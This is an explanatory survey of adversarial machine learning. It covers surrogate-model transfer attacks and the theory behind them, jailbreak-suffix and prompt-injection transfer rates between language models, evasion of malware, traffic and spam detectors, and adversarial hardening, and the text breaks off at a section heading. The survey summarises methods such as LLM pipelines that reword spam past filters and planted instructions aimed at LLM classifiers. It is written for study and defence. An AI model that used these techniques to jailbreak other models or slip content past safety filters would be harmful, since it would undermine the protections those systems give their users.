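An attacker who can't see inside a target, or can't send it many queries, can build an input that fools a surrogate model and then submit it to the target. The attacker owns the surrogate, so they can compute its gradient and test as many inputs as their computing time allows. The attack works only if it transfers, meaning that the input also fools the target. For someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or plants an injection in a stranger's inbox, this may be the only realistic way to optimise the input.

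The attacker can build the attack on an open model, a model trained on similar data, or a copy of the target trained on the target's outputs, as Pearce and Landers did using scores leaked from Proofpoint's mail filter.

### Copying a target that returns only labels

An attacker can make a useful copy without seeing any scores. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, began with a small set of typical inputs, asked the target to label them, and trained a neural network on the answers. They then made a new input from each old one:

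x_new = x + λ · sgn(∇F_y(x))

Here F_y(x) is the surrogate's output for y, the label that the target gave to x. The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, and λ sets the step size. The target labels the new inputs, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. The steps follow directions in which the surrogate's output changes, because matching the target's decision boundary requires more labels there. When the researchers used random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

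Each cycle doubles the number of inputs, so 100 images become 6,400 after six cycles. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after a few cycles and then create new inputs from only a fixed number of randomly chosen ones in each cycle. Three doublings followed by three cycles of 100 new images would take 1,100 queries.

The researchers tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them without revealing its design. When they started from 150 digits, their surrogate was only 81% accurate, compared with about 95% for the target, but MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 84.24% of the digits they altered using the surrogate. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, the surrogate was 67% accurate and the target misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. A surrogate can therefore be useful for an attack even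 if it classifies poorly.

They also attacked a road-sign classifier running on their own computer, and it misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered signs. The signs were digital images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the changes didn't have to survive being printed or filmed by a moving camera.

The surrogate and the target can be different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google using a surrogate built with logistic regression, a simple method that weights and adds up features. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of altered images of digits and Google's 88.94%.

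Transfer was less reliable among the models the researchers trained themselves. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits they had altered to fool logistic regression. A neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate. But the attack on decision trees changed the digits much less than the other attacks did, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of the surrogates.

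### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

Models trained for the same task may have similar decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many independent ways there are to push an input across a boundary. Suppose a change needs only a fraction α of the effect of the best change of the same size to cross the boundary. If the model is roughly linear near the input, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular changes will work, provided the input has at least that many features. For example, if a fifth of the effect is enough, up to 25 such changes will work.

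When two simple neural networks were trained on digits, an average of about 44 perpendicular changes fooled the source network, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. Random combinations of the changes fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. About 15 changes fooled the source, and only 2 of those also fooled the target.

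They also found that, in the direction of an attack, a typical digit lay 1.64 units from the source network's boundary, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 units from the source's. Training the target on adversarial examples widened this gap to 0.63. The attacks moved each digit by 5 units, far enough to cross both boundaries. This is why a high-confidence attack, which continues well past the source's boundary, is more likely to transfer.

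Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines the strength of a transferred attack. They treat each model's loss, a measure of its error, as roughly linear near the input. If the attacker moves the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With white-box access to the target, the angle is zero. At 60 degrees, the transferred attack has half the effect of a white-box attack of the same size, and at 90 degrees it has none. A target with a small gradient is harder to fool from any surrogate.

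The surrogate's stability also matters. If its loss changes a lot when the attacker retrains it on a different sample, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training run. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training a simple and a complex version of the surrogate with each of several learning methods. The simpler versions were generally better surrogates, though attacks built on them had to change the input more. In the digit recognition task, surrogates trained on a fifth of the available data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

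The main findings also held for Android malware in the DREBIN dataset, where the attacker could add up to 30 of the 5,000 features but could not remove any. However, random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool on digits but much harder to fool on malware. An attack on a digit can change almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to affect every tree. An attack that adds a few features to an app may leave many trees unaffected, so the limits on what an attacker can change also affect transfer.

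The malware results assume that the attacker knows the target's features, and the researchers edited feature vectors rather than building apps. But a malware detector's two classes, malicious and benign, make transfer easier. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, points out that attacks built on one many-class image classifier often cause errors in another but rarely produce the particular wrong label the attacker chose. When a two-class detector mislabels malware, it can only label it benign, which is what the attacker wants.

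### Two networks that compute the same function

Text jailbreaks can transfer between language models, and altered images can transfer between image classifiers. But in two studies from 2024, image jailbreaks failed to transfer between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its "representation space" usually can't.

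Representation space here means a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, not engineered features such as mean packet size. If two intrusion detectors take the same flow statistics as input, changing those statistics is an attack on the input in this paper's terms, although Pierazzi and colleagues would call it a feature-space attack.

The argument begins with a network that turns an input x into hidden activations h(x) and gives the score w · h(x). A second network has the same hidden layer, but rotated. In symbols, it uses the activations Q⁻¹h(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is the rotation. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same score for every input:

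(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹h(x)) = w · h(x)

A change δ to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds δ directly to the hidden activations, the first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which generally differ.

An attack that changes a network's hidden activations can fail on a second network that gives every input the same score, whereas an attack that changes the input works on both. Suppose the first network has two hidden units with activations 2 and 5 and weights 1 and 0, so its score is 2. Rotating the activations and weights by a quarter turn gives a second network with activations 5 and −2 and weights 0 and −1, and its score is also 2. If the attacker subtracts 3 from the first unit's activation in each network, the first network's score falls to −1, but the second's stays at 2 because it gives that unit no weight. If the attacker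 instead changes the input so that the first network's activations become −1 and 5, the second network's become 5 and 1, and both scores fall to −1.

Gupta and colleagues then choose the rotation at random and consider the strongest hidden-layer attack of a given size. Its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, averages zero because half of all rotations reverse the effect. Regardless of direction, the fraction is typically about √(2/(πH)) for a layer of H units, or 1.2% for 4,096 units.

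Under this formula, the harm halves each time the number of units quadruples, which is much slower than the exponential fall described in one of the paper's headings. The probability of a large effect does fall exponentially. With 4,096 units, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the original effect is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and don't compute exactly the same function. The proof shows that two models can behave identically without sharing hidden-layer attacks. It doesn't predict how often an attack on the input will transfer between real models, which is usually what an attacker needs to know.

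### Experiments on images and language

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used in training. They looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the networks they were built on, or slightly less well. Changes to hidden layers worked on the networks they were built on but rarely on others, with occasional exceptions at the earliest layer. Building the attack on seven networks at once worked no better than building it on one.

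In one study of language models, researchers built soft prompts, which are sequences of embeddings that an attacker optimises directly instead of choosing real tokens. They optimised soft prompts of 80 embeddings to make a model answer harmful requests, then tried them on other models with embeddings of the same length. The eight models included members of the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The soft prompts almost never worked on a model other than the one they were built for, but their success on that model also varied a lot between runs, which weakens the comparison.

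Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one small Llama model that had been further trained on different data. For the same text, the activations of these versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Another measure, which compares the overall arrangement of activations, was above 0.99 for the related versions but as high as 0.99 for some independent pairs, so a high value on that measure doesn't guarantee transfer.

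The vision-language experiments used 16 models, each combining an existing vision system with an existing language model. The researchers built text suffixes against two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0 to 100% for a single suffix, and tended to be higher when the source and target models used the same language model. Sharing a vision system made little or no difference, as expected, since the models received no images in this test.

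Gupta and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because of the projector, the component that converts the vision system's output into activations for the language model. Different projectors produce very different activations for the same picture. When they skipped the vision system and optimised the projector's output directly against the language model, the attacks transferred.

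This explanation is plausible for models assembled from separate parts, but it doesn't follow from the rotation argument. Pixels are an input, so by that proof an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function. The failures may simply occur because these models respond differently to strange images. The paper also cites image attacks that do transfer, for instance when the picture has a recognisable meaning or the attack aims at one particular answer.

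### How often do attacks transfer?

The table compares tests in the domains covered so far. The road-sign, malware and traffic figures come from the experiments already described.

| Attack | Built on | Tried on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak suffixes, 2023 | Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | 87.9% |
| | | PaLM-2 | 66% |
| | | GPT-4 | 53.6% |
| | | Claude-2 | 2.1% |
| Prompt injections, 2026 | Qwen3-4B | Other Qwen models | About 25–36% |
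| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | At most 7.7% |
| | | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Stop-sign stickers, 2018 | One research detector | Other research detectors | 18.9% |
| Road-sign patterns, 2024 | Two research detectors | Four commercial cars | 6.7% |
| Android malware, sent once, 2026 | Seven detector designs | Detectors of the same design | 59.4% |
| | | All pairings | 43.3% |
| Padded network traffic, 2024 | No model | Four flow-based detectors | 0–39.4% |

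The jailbreak figures come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient search. Vicuna is an open model based on Meta's Llama. The result for Claude-2 already showed that transfer depended heavily on the target, although the high rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it seem that anyone with an open model could break a closed one. The paper sometimes counts an attack as successful if any one of several suffixes works, which gives higher rates than averaging over the suffixes.

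Later work found that a suffix built on one model may fail even on a closely related one. *AmpleGCG* (2024), which trained a language model to generate suffixes, reported that those built on Vicuna-7B transferred poorly to Llama-2-7B-Chat, although both models came from the same base model. Suffixes built on the Llama model were also hard to transfer to Vicuna, but an attacker was much more likely to succeed with 100 suffixes from the generator than with one.

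Transfer between two models also depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. The paper describes Llama 3.2 as the more aligned model, meaning its developers had trained it more thoroughly to refuse. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that the target's vulnerability matters whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Some requests were also easier to jailbreak than others, and some suffixes worked on many more requests than other suffixes did.

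The 2026 figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which tested injections on agents in AgentDojo. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's action.

These transfer rates include only injections that had already worked on the source model. If an attack works on 40% of tasks against the source and 30% of those successes transfer, the attacker succeeds against the target on 12% of all tasks. The rates on GPT-5 are low partly because it was hard to attack even directly. When Hofer and colleagues did so, with a search that rewrote the injection after each response, only about 5% of attempts succeeded.

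The fall from 87.9% to under 2% does not measure how much safer models became in three years, because the 2023 suffixes were jailbreaks, the 2026 attacks were injections, and the two studies counted success differently. A low transfer rate also does not mean that a model is secure. Injections transferred from Qwen rarely worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the search by Nasr and colleagues, which could react to the target's responses, always succeeded against the larger, undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

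Hofer and colleagues did find good transfer between tasks. An injection optimised over several tasks often worked on new tasks, and even in a different simulated workplace, as long as the model stayed the same. They suggest this is partly because the agent's own instructions already describe the available tools, so the injection only has to redirect the agent.

The 6.7% figure for commercial cars covers only attempts to hide a sign, so it doesn't measure how often fake signs built on a surrogate model would transfer to those cars.

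The traffic row doesn't measure transfer in the strict sense, because nobody optimised the padding against any detector. To measure transfer, elShehaby and Matrawy would have had to build traffic against one detector and replay it to the others. Verkerken and colleagues' test of changed password-guessing commands has the same limitation. For mail filters, the attack on Proofpoint used a surrogate, but AVID gives no success rate for it.

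### What the surrogate and the target must share

Most of the early experiments used digital images, for which the surrogate and target receive the same pixels. An attacker who changes real objects also has to consider how each model turns the object into features. If T is the attacker's change to an object z, and φ is the target's feature mapping, the change that reaches the target's classifier is

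φ(T(z)) − φ(z)

If this is zero, the attack can't transfer, however well it worked on the surrogate.

The padded network flow illustrates this. With p bytes of padding per packet, the original detector's score is 2 − 0.02p, so just over 100 bytes evade it. Suppose this detector is the surrogate, and the target uses the same two features with slightly different weights:

score = 4 − 0.035 · (mean packet size) + 0.002 · (total bytes) = 2.5 − 0.015p

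With 101 bytes of padding, the attack still triggers an alert from the target, but with 170 bytes it evades both detectors. The attacker can compensate for the difference between the detectors' weights by pushing the attack further past the surrogate's decision boundary.

Now suppose the target uses only the number of packets and the number of failed logins. Padding changes neither, so it won't help the attacker. A detector that uses the size of the largest packet shares no feature with the surrogate, but padding can still affect its output by making that packet larger. An attack can therefore work on a model with different features, provided that the attacker's change affects something the target measures and moves its score in the attacker's favor.

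Attacks don't always transfer between models that share a feature mapping, either. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. Only the quadratic model could multiply the two values and use the result. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks no longer transferred between them because the models relied on different properties of the same pixels.

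The results on Android malware fit this account. When each app was sent only once, very few evaded the hardest target if the surrogate differed from it in design, feature set and training period. McFadden and colleagues changed all three together in that comparison, so the different features may not explain the whole drop in evasion. But code fragments chosen for their effect on one feature set can have quite different side effects in another.

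Some attacks avoid the problem of transferring between models by changing something that every likely target uses. The laser that Sato and colleagues aimed at a car's lidar made it lose echoes, which affects all software that depends on them. The reworded phishing emails that Afane and colleagues tested worked against three different mail filters without a surrogate model, because all three filters respond to wording.

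Language models have more in common than most detectors do, since they all read text and their developers train them to follow instructions. Zou and colleagues report that adversarial suffixes can transfer even between models with different vocabularies, which split the same suffix into different tokens.

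## Do attack methods and defences carry over between domains?

The claim that attacks or defences carry over from one domain to another could mean that a single altered object fools systems in both, that the same search algorithm works in both once somebody has rewritten the changes it makes, or that a defence trained on one kind of attack stops another kind. The first is possible only if both systems can process the object. Two language models can process the same suffix, even if they split it into different tokens, but a mail filter can't process a road sign. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

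Asking whether a single object can fool systems in two domains makes sense only if both systems can examine it. An Android malware detector's feature mapping checks a program for permissions and function calls. A stop sign has neither, so the mapping can't produce a feature vector for it. A mail filter and an antivirus program might both scan an attached PDF, but each computes its own features, so an attacker's change has to shift both scores towards benign. The main exception is a filter, detector or car that runs on a language model, since text that misleads the model may then work in several products.

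### Reusing the search

Algorithms are easier to reuse. Song and colleagues wrote their bandit attack for Windows malware, and McFadden and colleagues successfully adapted it to Android. They kept the rule for choosing among changes but needed a new set of changes, because a section of a Windows file is useless in an Android app. Researchers have also used evolutionary search on PDFs, Windows programs and prompt injections.

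Maxime Cordy, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, says in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* that problem-space attacks do not generalise beyond one domain because they rely on specific transformations. He is right about the transformations, but the bandit shows that the search method used with them can carry over to another domain.

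Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues tried to make more of the attack reusable by working only with feature vectors. Their 2022 framework has a language for writing down a domain's rules, and two attacks that accept any rules written in it. A rule can limit one feature or relate several. In the padded network flow, for instance, total bytes must equal the number of packets times the mean packet size. A search can use such a rule by turning it into a penalty:

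penalty = |total bytes − packets · mean packet size|

A flow with 10 packets, 1,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 100 bytes has a penalty of 0. Changing only the mean to 151 bytes makes the flow impossible and raises the penalty to 510.

One of the two attacks, C-PGD, adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes small steps along the gradient and pulls the vector back whenever it moves too far from the original. C-PGD also penalises steps that break rules, but this works only for rules that have a gradient. The requirement that a flow contain a whole number of packets has no gradient, so C-PGD has to repair such features afterwards, which can undo the attack. Cordy attributes C-PGD's limited success to the many rules of this kind that the team met in practice.

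The other attack, MoEvA2, needs no gradient. It evolves a population of vectors and scores each by whether the model misclassifies it, how far it is from the original, and how well it satisfies the rules.

The researchers attacked neural networks and random forests trained for credit approval, network traffic classification, malware detection and phishing URL detection. According to TechTalks, attacks that ignored the rules failed, while MoEvA2 succeeded up to 100% of the time in some applications. These results are good evidence that one algorithm can work in very different domains.

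But these successes are in feature space, and a vector that obeys every written rule may still match no real object. Verkerken and colleagues' feature-space imitations of a modified password-guessing attack also obeyed the rules of network traffic, and they fooled three detectors that caught the real modified attack. The framework lets the search for vectors carry over between domains, but it doesn't solve the inverse feature-mapping problem of turning a vector back into a real object.

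### What each new domain costs

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) compared how much work different attacks require. The table gives the paper's figures for Windows malware, where the problem-space attack was AIMED, a genetic search that alters the program file itself.

| Attack | What someone must supply | Time per example |
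|---|---|---|
| PGD | Data in a suitable format | 0.002 seconds |
| MoEvA2 | Rules in mathematical form, usually from an expert in the domain | 36 seconds |
| AIMED | Changes to real files, a check that the malware still works, and an isolated machine to run it on | 45.3 seconds |

The gap was much smaller in other domains. An attack that replaces words with synonyms took 0.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.15 seconds for one that misspells words.

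No general algorithm supplies the entries in the last row. An attacker who moves from malware to road signs needs a simulation of camera angles and lighting instead of a sandbox, and one who moves to language models needs a way to decide whether a reply is harmful. The feedback also changes, so a search that relies on the target's scores may have to work with only a dashboard that either shows a sign or doesn't.

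### Training on cheap examples

The cost matters to defenders too, because they need adversarial examples in bulk. Hardening a model means training it on altered inputs with their correct labels. In its standard form, adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training example, y its correct label, L the model's error, and E the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is an attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that gives the largest error. The model therefore learns to resist the changes that attack can find.

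Simonetto and colleagues retrained their models on examples from C-PGD and MoEvA2. TechTalks calls this an effective defence, but also reports that MoEvA2 retained around 85% efficiency, so retraining did little against the stronger attack. The researchers then added non-differentiable features to the model, which cut the success of gradient attacks to nearly zero and made MoEvA2 run for ten times as many generations. These features may be less of an obstacle in the problem space, because the detector computes their values from the real object and the attacker doesn't have to work them out.

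Cordy hoped to reduce the computation needed for hardening by mixing feasible examples with infeasible ones, which take less computation to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who include both Cordy and Simonetto, hardened models on infeasible examples alone and attacked them with feasible ones in three tasks. Each task tests whether a defence carries over between attacks within one domain, and comparing the tasks shows whether the same method of defence works in different domains.

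**Botnet traffic.** The researchers trained neural networks to recognise the traffic of three botnets from flow statistics. The realistic attack, FENCE, finds the feature with the steepest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the features tied to it. All of its vectors obeyed the known rules of network traffic, while none from PGD, the unrealistic attack, did. The table shows the percentage of FENCE's altered flows that each detector still recognised.

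| Botnet | No hardening | Hardened on PGD | Hardened on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |

Hardening on PGD's impossible vectors protected the detectors completely and harmed ordinary detection less than hardening on FENCE did. ROC AUC measures ordinary detection as the chance that a detector ranks a random botnet flow as more suspicious than a random normal one. For the Virut detector, it fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after hardening on PGD and to 71.9% after hardening on FENCE. The Rbot detector scored only 63.5% before hardening, and guessing would score 50%, so its perfect resistance is of little use.

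FENCE also edits numbers rather than traffic. It is supposed to create only vectors that real traffic could produce, but the experiment generated no traffic. The result therefore shows that unconstrained numerical examples can protect against constrained numerical ones.

In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied a feature-space attack and a problem-space attack to normal and denial-of-service traffic collected in a controlled testbed. They studied whether a simple gradient attack is suitable for hardening detectors against the problem-space attack. Based on their results, they called for a critical look at feature-space changes in this field and more basic research on protection against problem-space attacks. It is therefore risky to assume that the botnet result applies to intrusion detection in general.

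**Text.** The models classified film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells the words that most affect the model's classification. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The researchers trained each model for one round on ordinary text and four on altered text. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that the models classified correctly after this training.

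| Texts | Attack | No hardening | Hardened on misspellings | Hardened on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

The PWWS rows are the fairer comparison, because no model had trained on that attack. Hardening on misspellings gave between about a third and just over half of the improvement from hardening on TextFooler. Continuing for up to 20 rounds, with four times as many misspelled examples, didn't close the gap. Even the best model misclassified more than half of the altered texts, so hardening on realistic examples was hardly a solution either. The researchers call the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible, though accuracy on tweets fell by almost 4 percentage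 points after hardening on misspellings.

Dyrmishi and colleagues count misspellings as unrealistic because they break the rules of good text, and a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks, against 7.3% for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. But spammers who put punctuation in the middle of "Viagra" were attacking real filters, and their customers could still read the word. Synonyms aren't always convincing either. In the paper's example, "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". Which examples are realistic depends on what the attacker's text has to achieve, so a defender can't simply reuse the classification from another task.

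**Windows malware.** The researchers retrained a random forest on altered versions of 1,500 malicious programs. A forest has no gradient, so they ran PGD on a neural network of about equal accuracy. They used MoEvA2 with and without rules about the file format. They then tested each retrained forest by running AIMED on malware it normally recognised.

| Retrained on | Accuracy on ordinary files | Accuracy on AIMED's malware |
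|---|---|---|
| No altered files | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's own examples helped, cutting the share of malware missed from about 24% to 5%. MoEvA2's examples satisfied every rule the researchers had written down but did not help. Raising the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 made no difference.

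Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they won't help in any number. The evidence for this is thin. At the speeds they report, 1,500 AIMED examples take about 19 hours and 6,000 PGD examples take 12 seconds, so PGD could generate about 34 million examples in the time AIMED takes to generate 1,500. The results stayed flat over a fourfold increase in the number of examples, which makes a late improvement unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

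### Why did the same recipe give three results?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an example. They measure whether the movements point the same way using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also define an attack's aggressiveness as

distance from the original to the altered example / distance from the original to the nearest genuine example of the target class

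For malware, the denominator is the distance to the nearest benign program that the model classifies correctly. The table gives the averages, and the unrealistic attack on malware is PGD.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
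| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

They conclude that unrealistic examples help if they move in the same direction as realistic ones, about as far, and by changing the same features. The unrealistic malware examples clearly don't meet these conditions. PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features slightly, and MoEvA2 changed mostly byte frequencies, which it could alter without breaking the rules. AIMED changed many features that record imported system functions, including 266 that differed in every altered file. The rules also allowed it to change the features for imported libraries, but it never did, because none of its transformations adds a library. A list of permitted feature values doesn't show this limit, which comes from the transformations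 themselves.

The explanation is less convincing for the other two tasks. The attacks on film reviews match each other in direction about as well as the attacks on Neris do, and match much better in size, yet gave only partial protection. However, the researchers measured text in the model's last hidden layer and traffic in its input features, so the numbers may not be comparable. AIMED's average of 42.26 is also doubtful, because the paper gives it a standard deviation of 0, while MoEvA2 has an average of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629. If the two deviations were swapped, a few extreme files could account for most of AIMED's average.

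A better explanation for the difference between text and botnets may be that the easily generated examples cover less of the realistic attack in text. For positive film reviews, the synonym examples were 71.7% more spread out than the misspelled ones, so training on misspellings left many weaknesses unfixed. The botnet detector had one large weakness, a feature that counts bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses. Both attacks changed this feature more than any other, so training on either one fixed the weakness. For agents, He and colleagues gave a similar explanation of why training on a few reworded injection strategies protected them poorly.

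Besides their domains, the experiments differ in the kind of model and the hardening procedure they used, and in the malware test PGD's examples came from a surrogate. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) stresses that whether adversarial training works depends on the model's architecture and the structure of its feature space. A neural network might have responded differently from the forest to the same malware.

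### Hardening with real changes

If easily generated examples are unreliable, a defender can generate training examples in the problem space instead. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) does so with reinforcement learning, allowing only changes that someone could make to a real program. The method avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem because it starts with real changes and then computes their features. After a few rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate consistently fell to 0%.

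The method also has theoretical guarantees, but they hold only against a particular set of attacker capabilities. This limit matters because McFadden and colleagues' retrained Android detectors nearly always failed once the attacker had code fragments missing from their training. The AIMED-hardened forest was tested only against AIMED, so its 95% may depend just as much on the list of changes used in training.

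Hardening a model against one set of changes can weaken it against another. *How to Train your Antivirus* cites earlier work in which careless adversarial training had this effect. In intrusion detection, this could happen if a detector retrained on padded flows learned to rely less on byte counts and more on the number of packets, which padding doesn't change. An attacker could then repack the same data into fewer packets, changing the feature the detector now relies on.

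In the extended version of the Android study by Pierazzi and colleagues, Cortellazzi and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a possible defence for the two detectors in several scenarios. They still describe the automated production of evasive malware as a realistic threat.

Some defences rely on the attacker's constraints and don't need to anticipate each attack. ADD, from *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (2025), relies on the observation that real changes to an app can alter only some of its features. It rechecks only the apps that the main detector has passed as benign, since malware authors have no reason to make their programs look malicious. This limits its effect on ordinary detection. elShehaby and Matrawy applied a similar idea to network traffic by training detectors on features that attackers can't easily change.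 The principle works in both domains, but the list of features doesn't transfer. Defenders have to draw up a new list for each domain, based on what attackers there can do, and revise it when attackers find another way to change the object.

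## What happens when the filter, the detector or the car runs on a language model?

If developers build a mail filter, an intrusion detector and a car around a language model, each system describes its input in a prompt and the model outputs "spam", "attack" or "brake". The three systems share the last steps of their feature mappings, from tokens to internal activations, so a weakness in those steps could expose all of them to the same kind of attack.

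How much an attacker gains depends on what they can get into the prompt.

| System | What enters the prompt | What an attacker can put there |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | The message | Any text |
| Flow-based intrusion detector | Numbers and protocol names in fixed slots | Some of the numbers, within limits |
| Driving agent that reads a description of the scene | Labels, positions and speeds in fixed slots | False labels or numbers, by deceiving a sensor |
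| Driving agent that sees camera images | The picture, with any writing in it | Any text the camera can read |

An attacker who can write sentences into the prompt can plant an instruction, which the model may follow. Any attacker can instead alter the evidence, by rewording an email or shifting a number, so that the model reaches the wrong conclusion while following its developer's instructions. Spammers altered evidence long before language models existed, so only planted instructions are a new kind of attack.

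### Giving orders to a spam filter

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of attack on the same two spam filters, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, each prompted to classify a message. The attacker saw only the label. The rewording attacks could change the message freely as long as a language model rated the new version close enough in meaning, and they had up to eight rounds of feedback.

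Dynamic Deceptor, a rewording attack, uses several language models. The first explains why the filter labelled the message as spam, the second turns that explanation into rewriting instructions, and the third follows them. If the filter still catches the message, the next round begins with an explanation of the failure. Static Deceptor skips the explanation and uses one model to choose the changes.

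For each filter, the table shows the share of previously caught spam that got through after the attack. The older rewording attack adds typos, swaps in synonyms and paraphrases text without analyzing the filter's decision.

| Attack | Llama, text messages | Llama, second spam collection | GPT-4o, text messages | GPT-4o, second spam collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Deceptor | 63.5% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 47.4% |
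| Static Deceptor | 74.0% | 75.4% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| Planted instructions | 38.1% | 67.3% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Older rewording attack | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Planted instructions worked fairly well on Llama but almost never on GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues say this is because GPT-4o was trained to prioritize the developer's instructions over text from users, while Llama treats both as one stream of text.

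A simple detector built on a language model caught every planted instruction without a false alarm, but missed between 92% and 100% of the reworded spam. Using a model to paraphrase each message before filtering stopped 54% of the successful planted instructions in Llama's text messages and 88.5% in the second collection, but only 14% to 40% of the successful rewordings. A planted instruction also has to supply the right answer to an operator's prompt that the spammer can't see, whereas rewording doesn't depend on how the prompt is phrased.

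The rewording rates probably overstate what a spammer would achieve. The attack often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders, and many of Static Deceptor's messages to Llama contained only fragments of the original. Counting a message with no link as a success is like counting malware that no longer runs. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the details back by hand, but a link is evidence of spam, and they did not test whether the messages would still get through with their links restored.

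The main test also gave the attacker the same model as the filter, but the attack doesn't require this. When GPT-4o reworded messages for a Llama filter, 53.1% of the text messages and 47.8% of the second collection got through. Messages that had fooled one of these filters also fooled a separate classifier 82% to 99% of the time, although that classifier caught about 90% of unaltered spam. These rates are high for transfer between models, probably because the attack makes spam read like ordinary mail, which any filter that judges wording will tend to accept.

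Rewording a message with Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents using GPT-4o. A spammer who sends the same reworded message to a million people pays that only once, but rewording each copy separately would cost about $70,000.

### Intrusion detectors that read numbers as text

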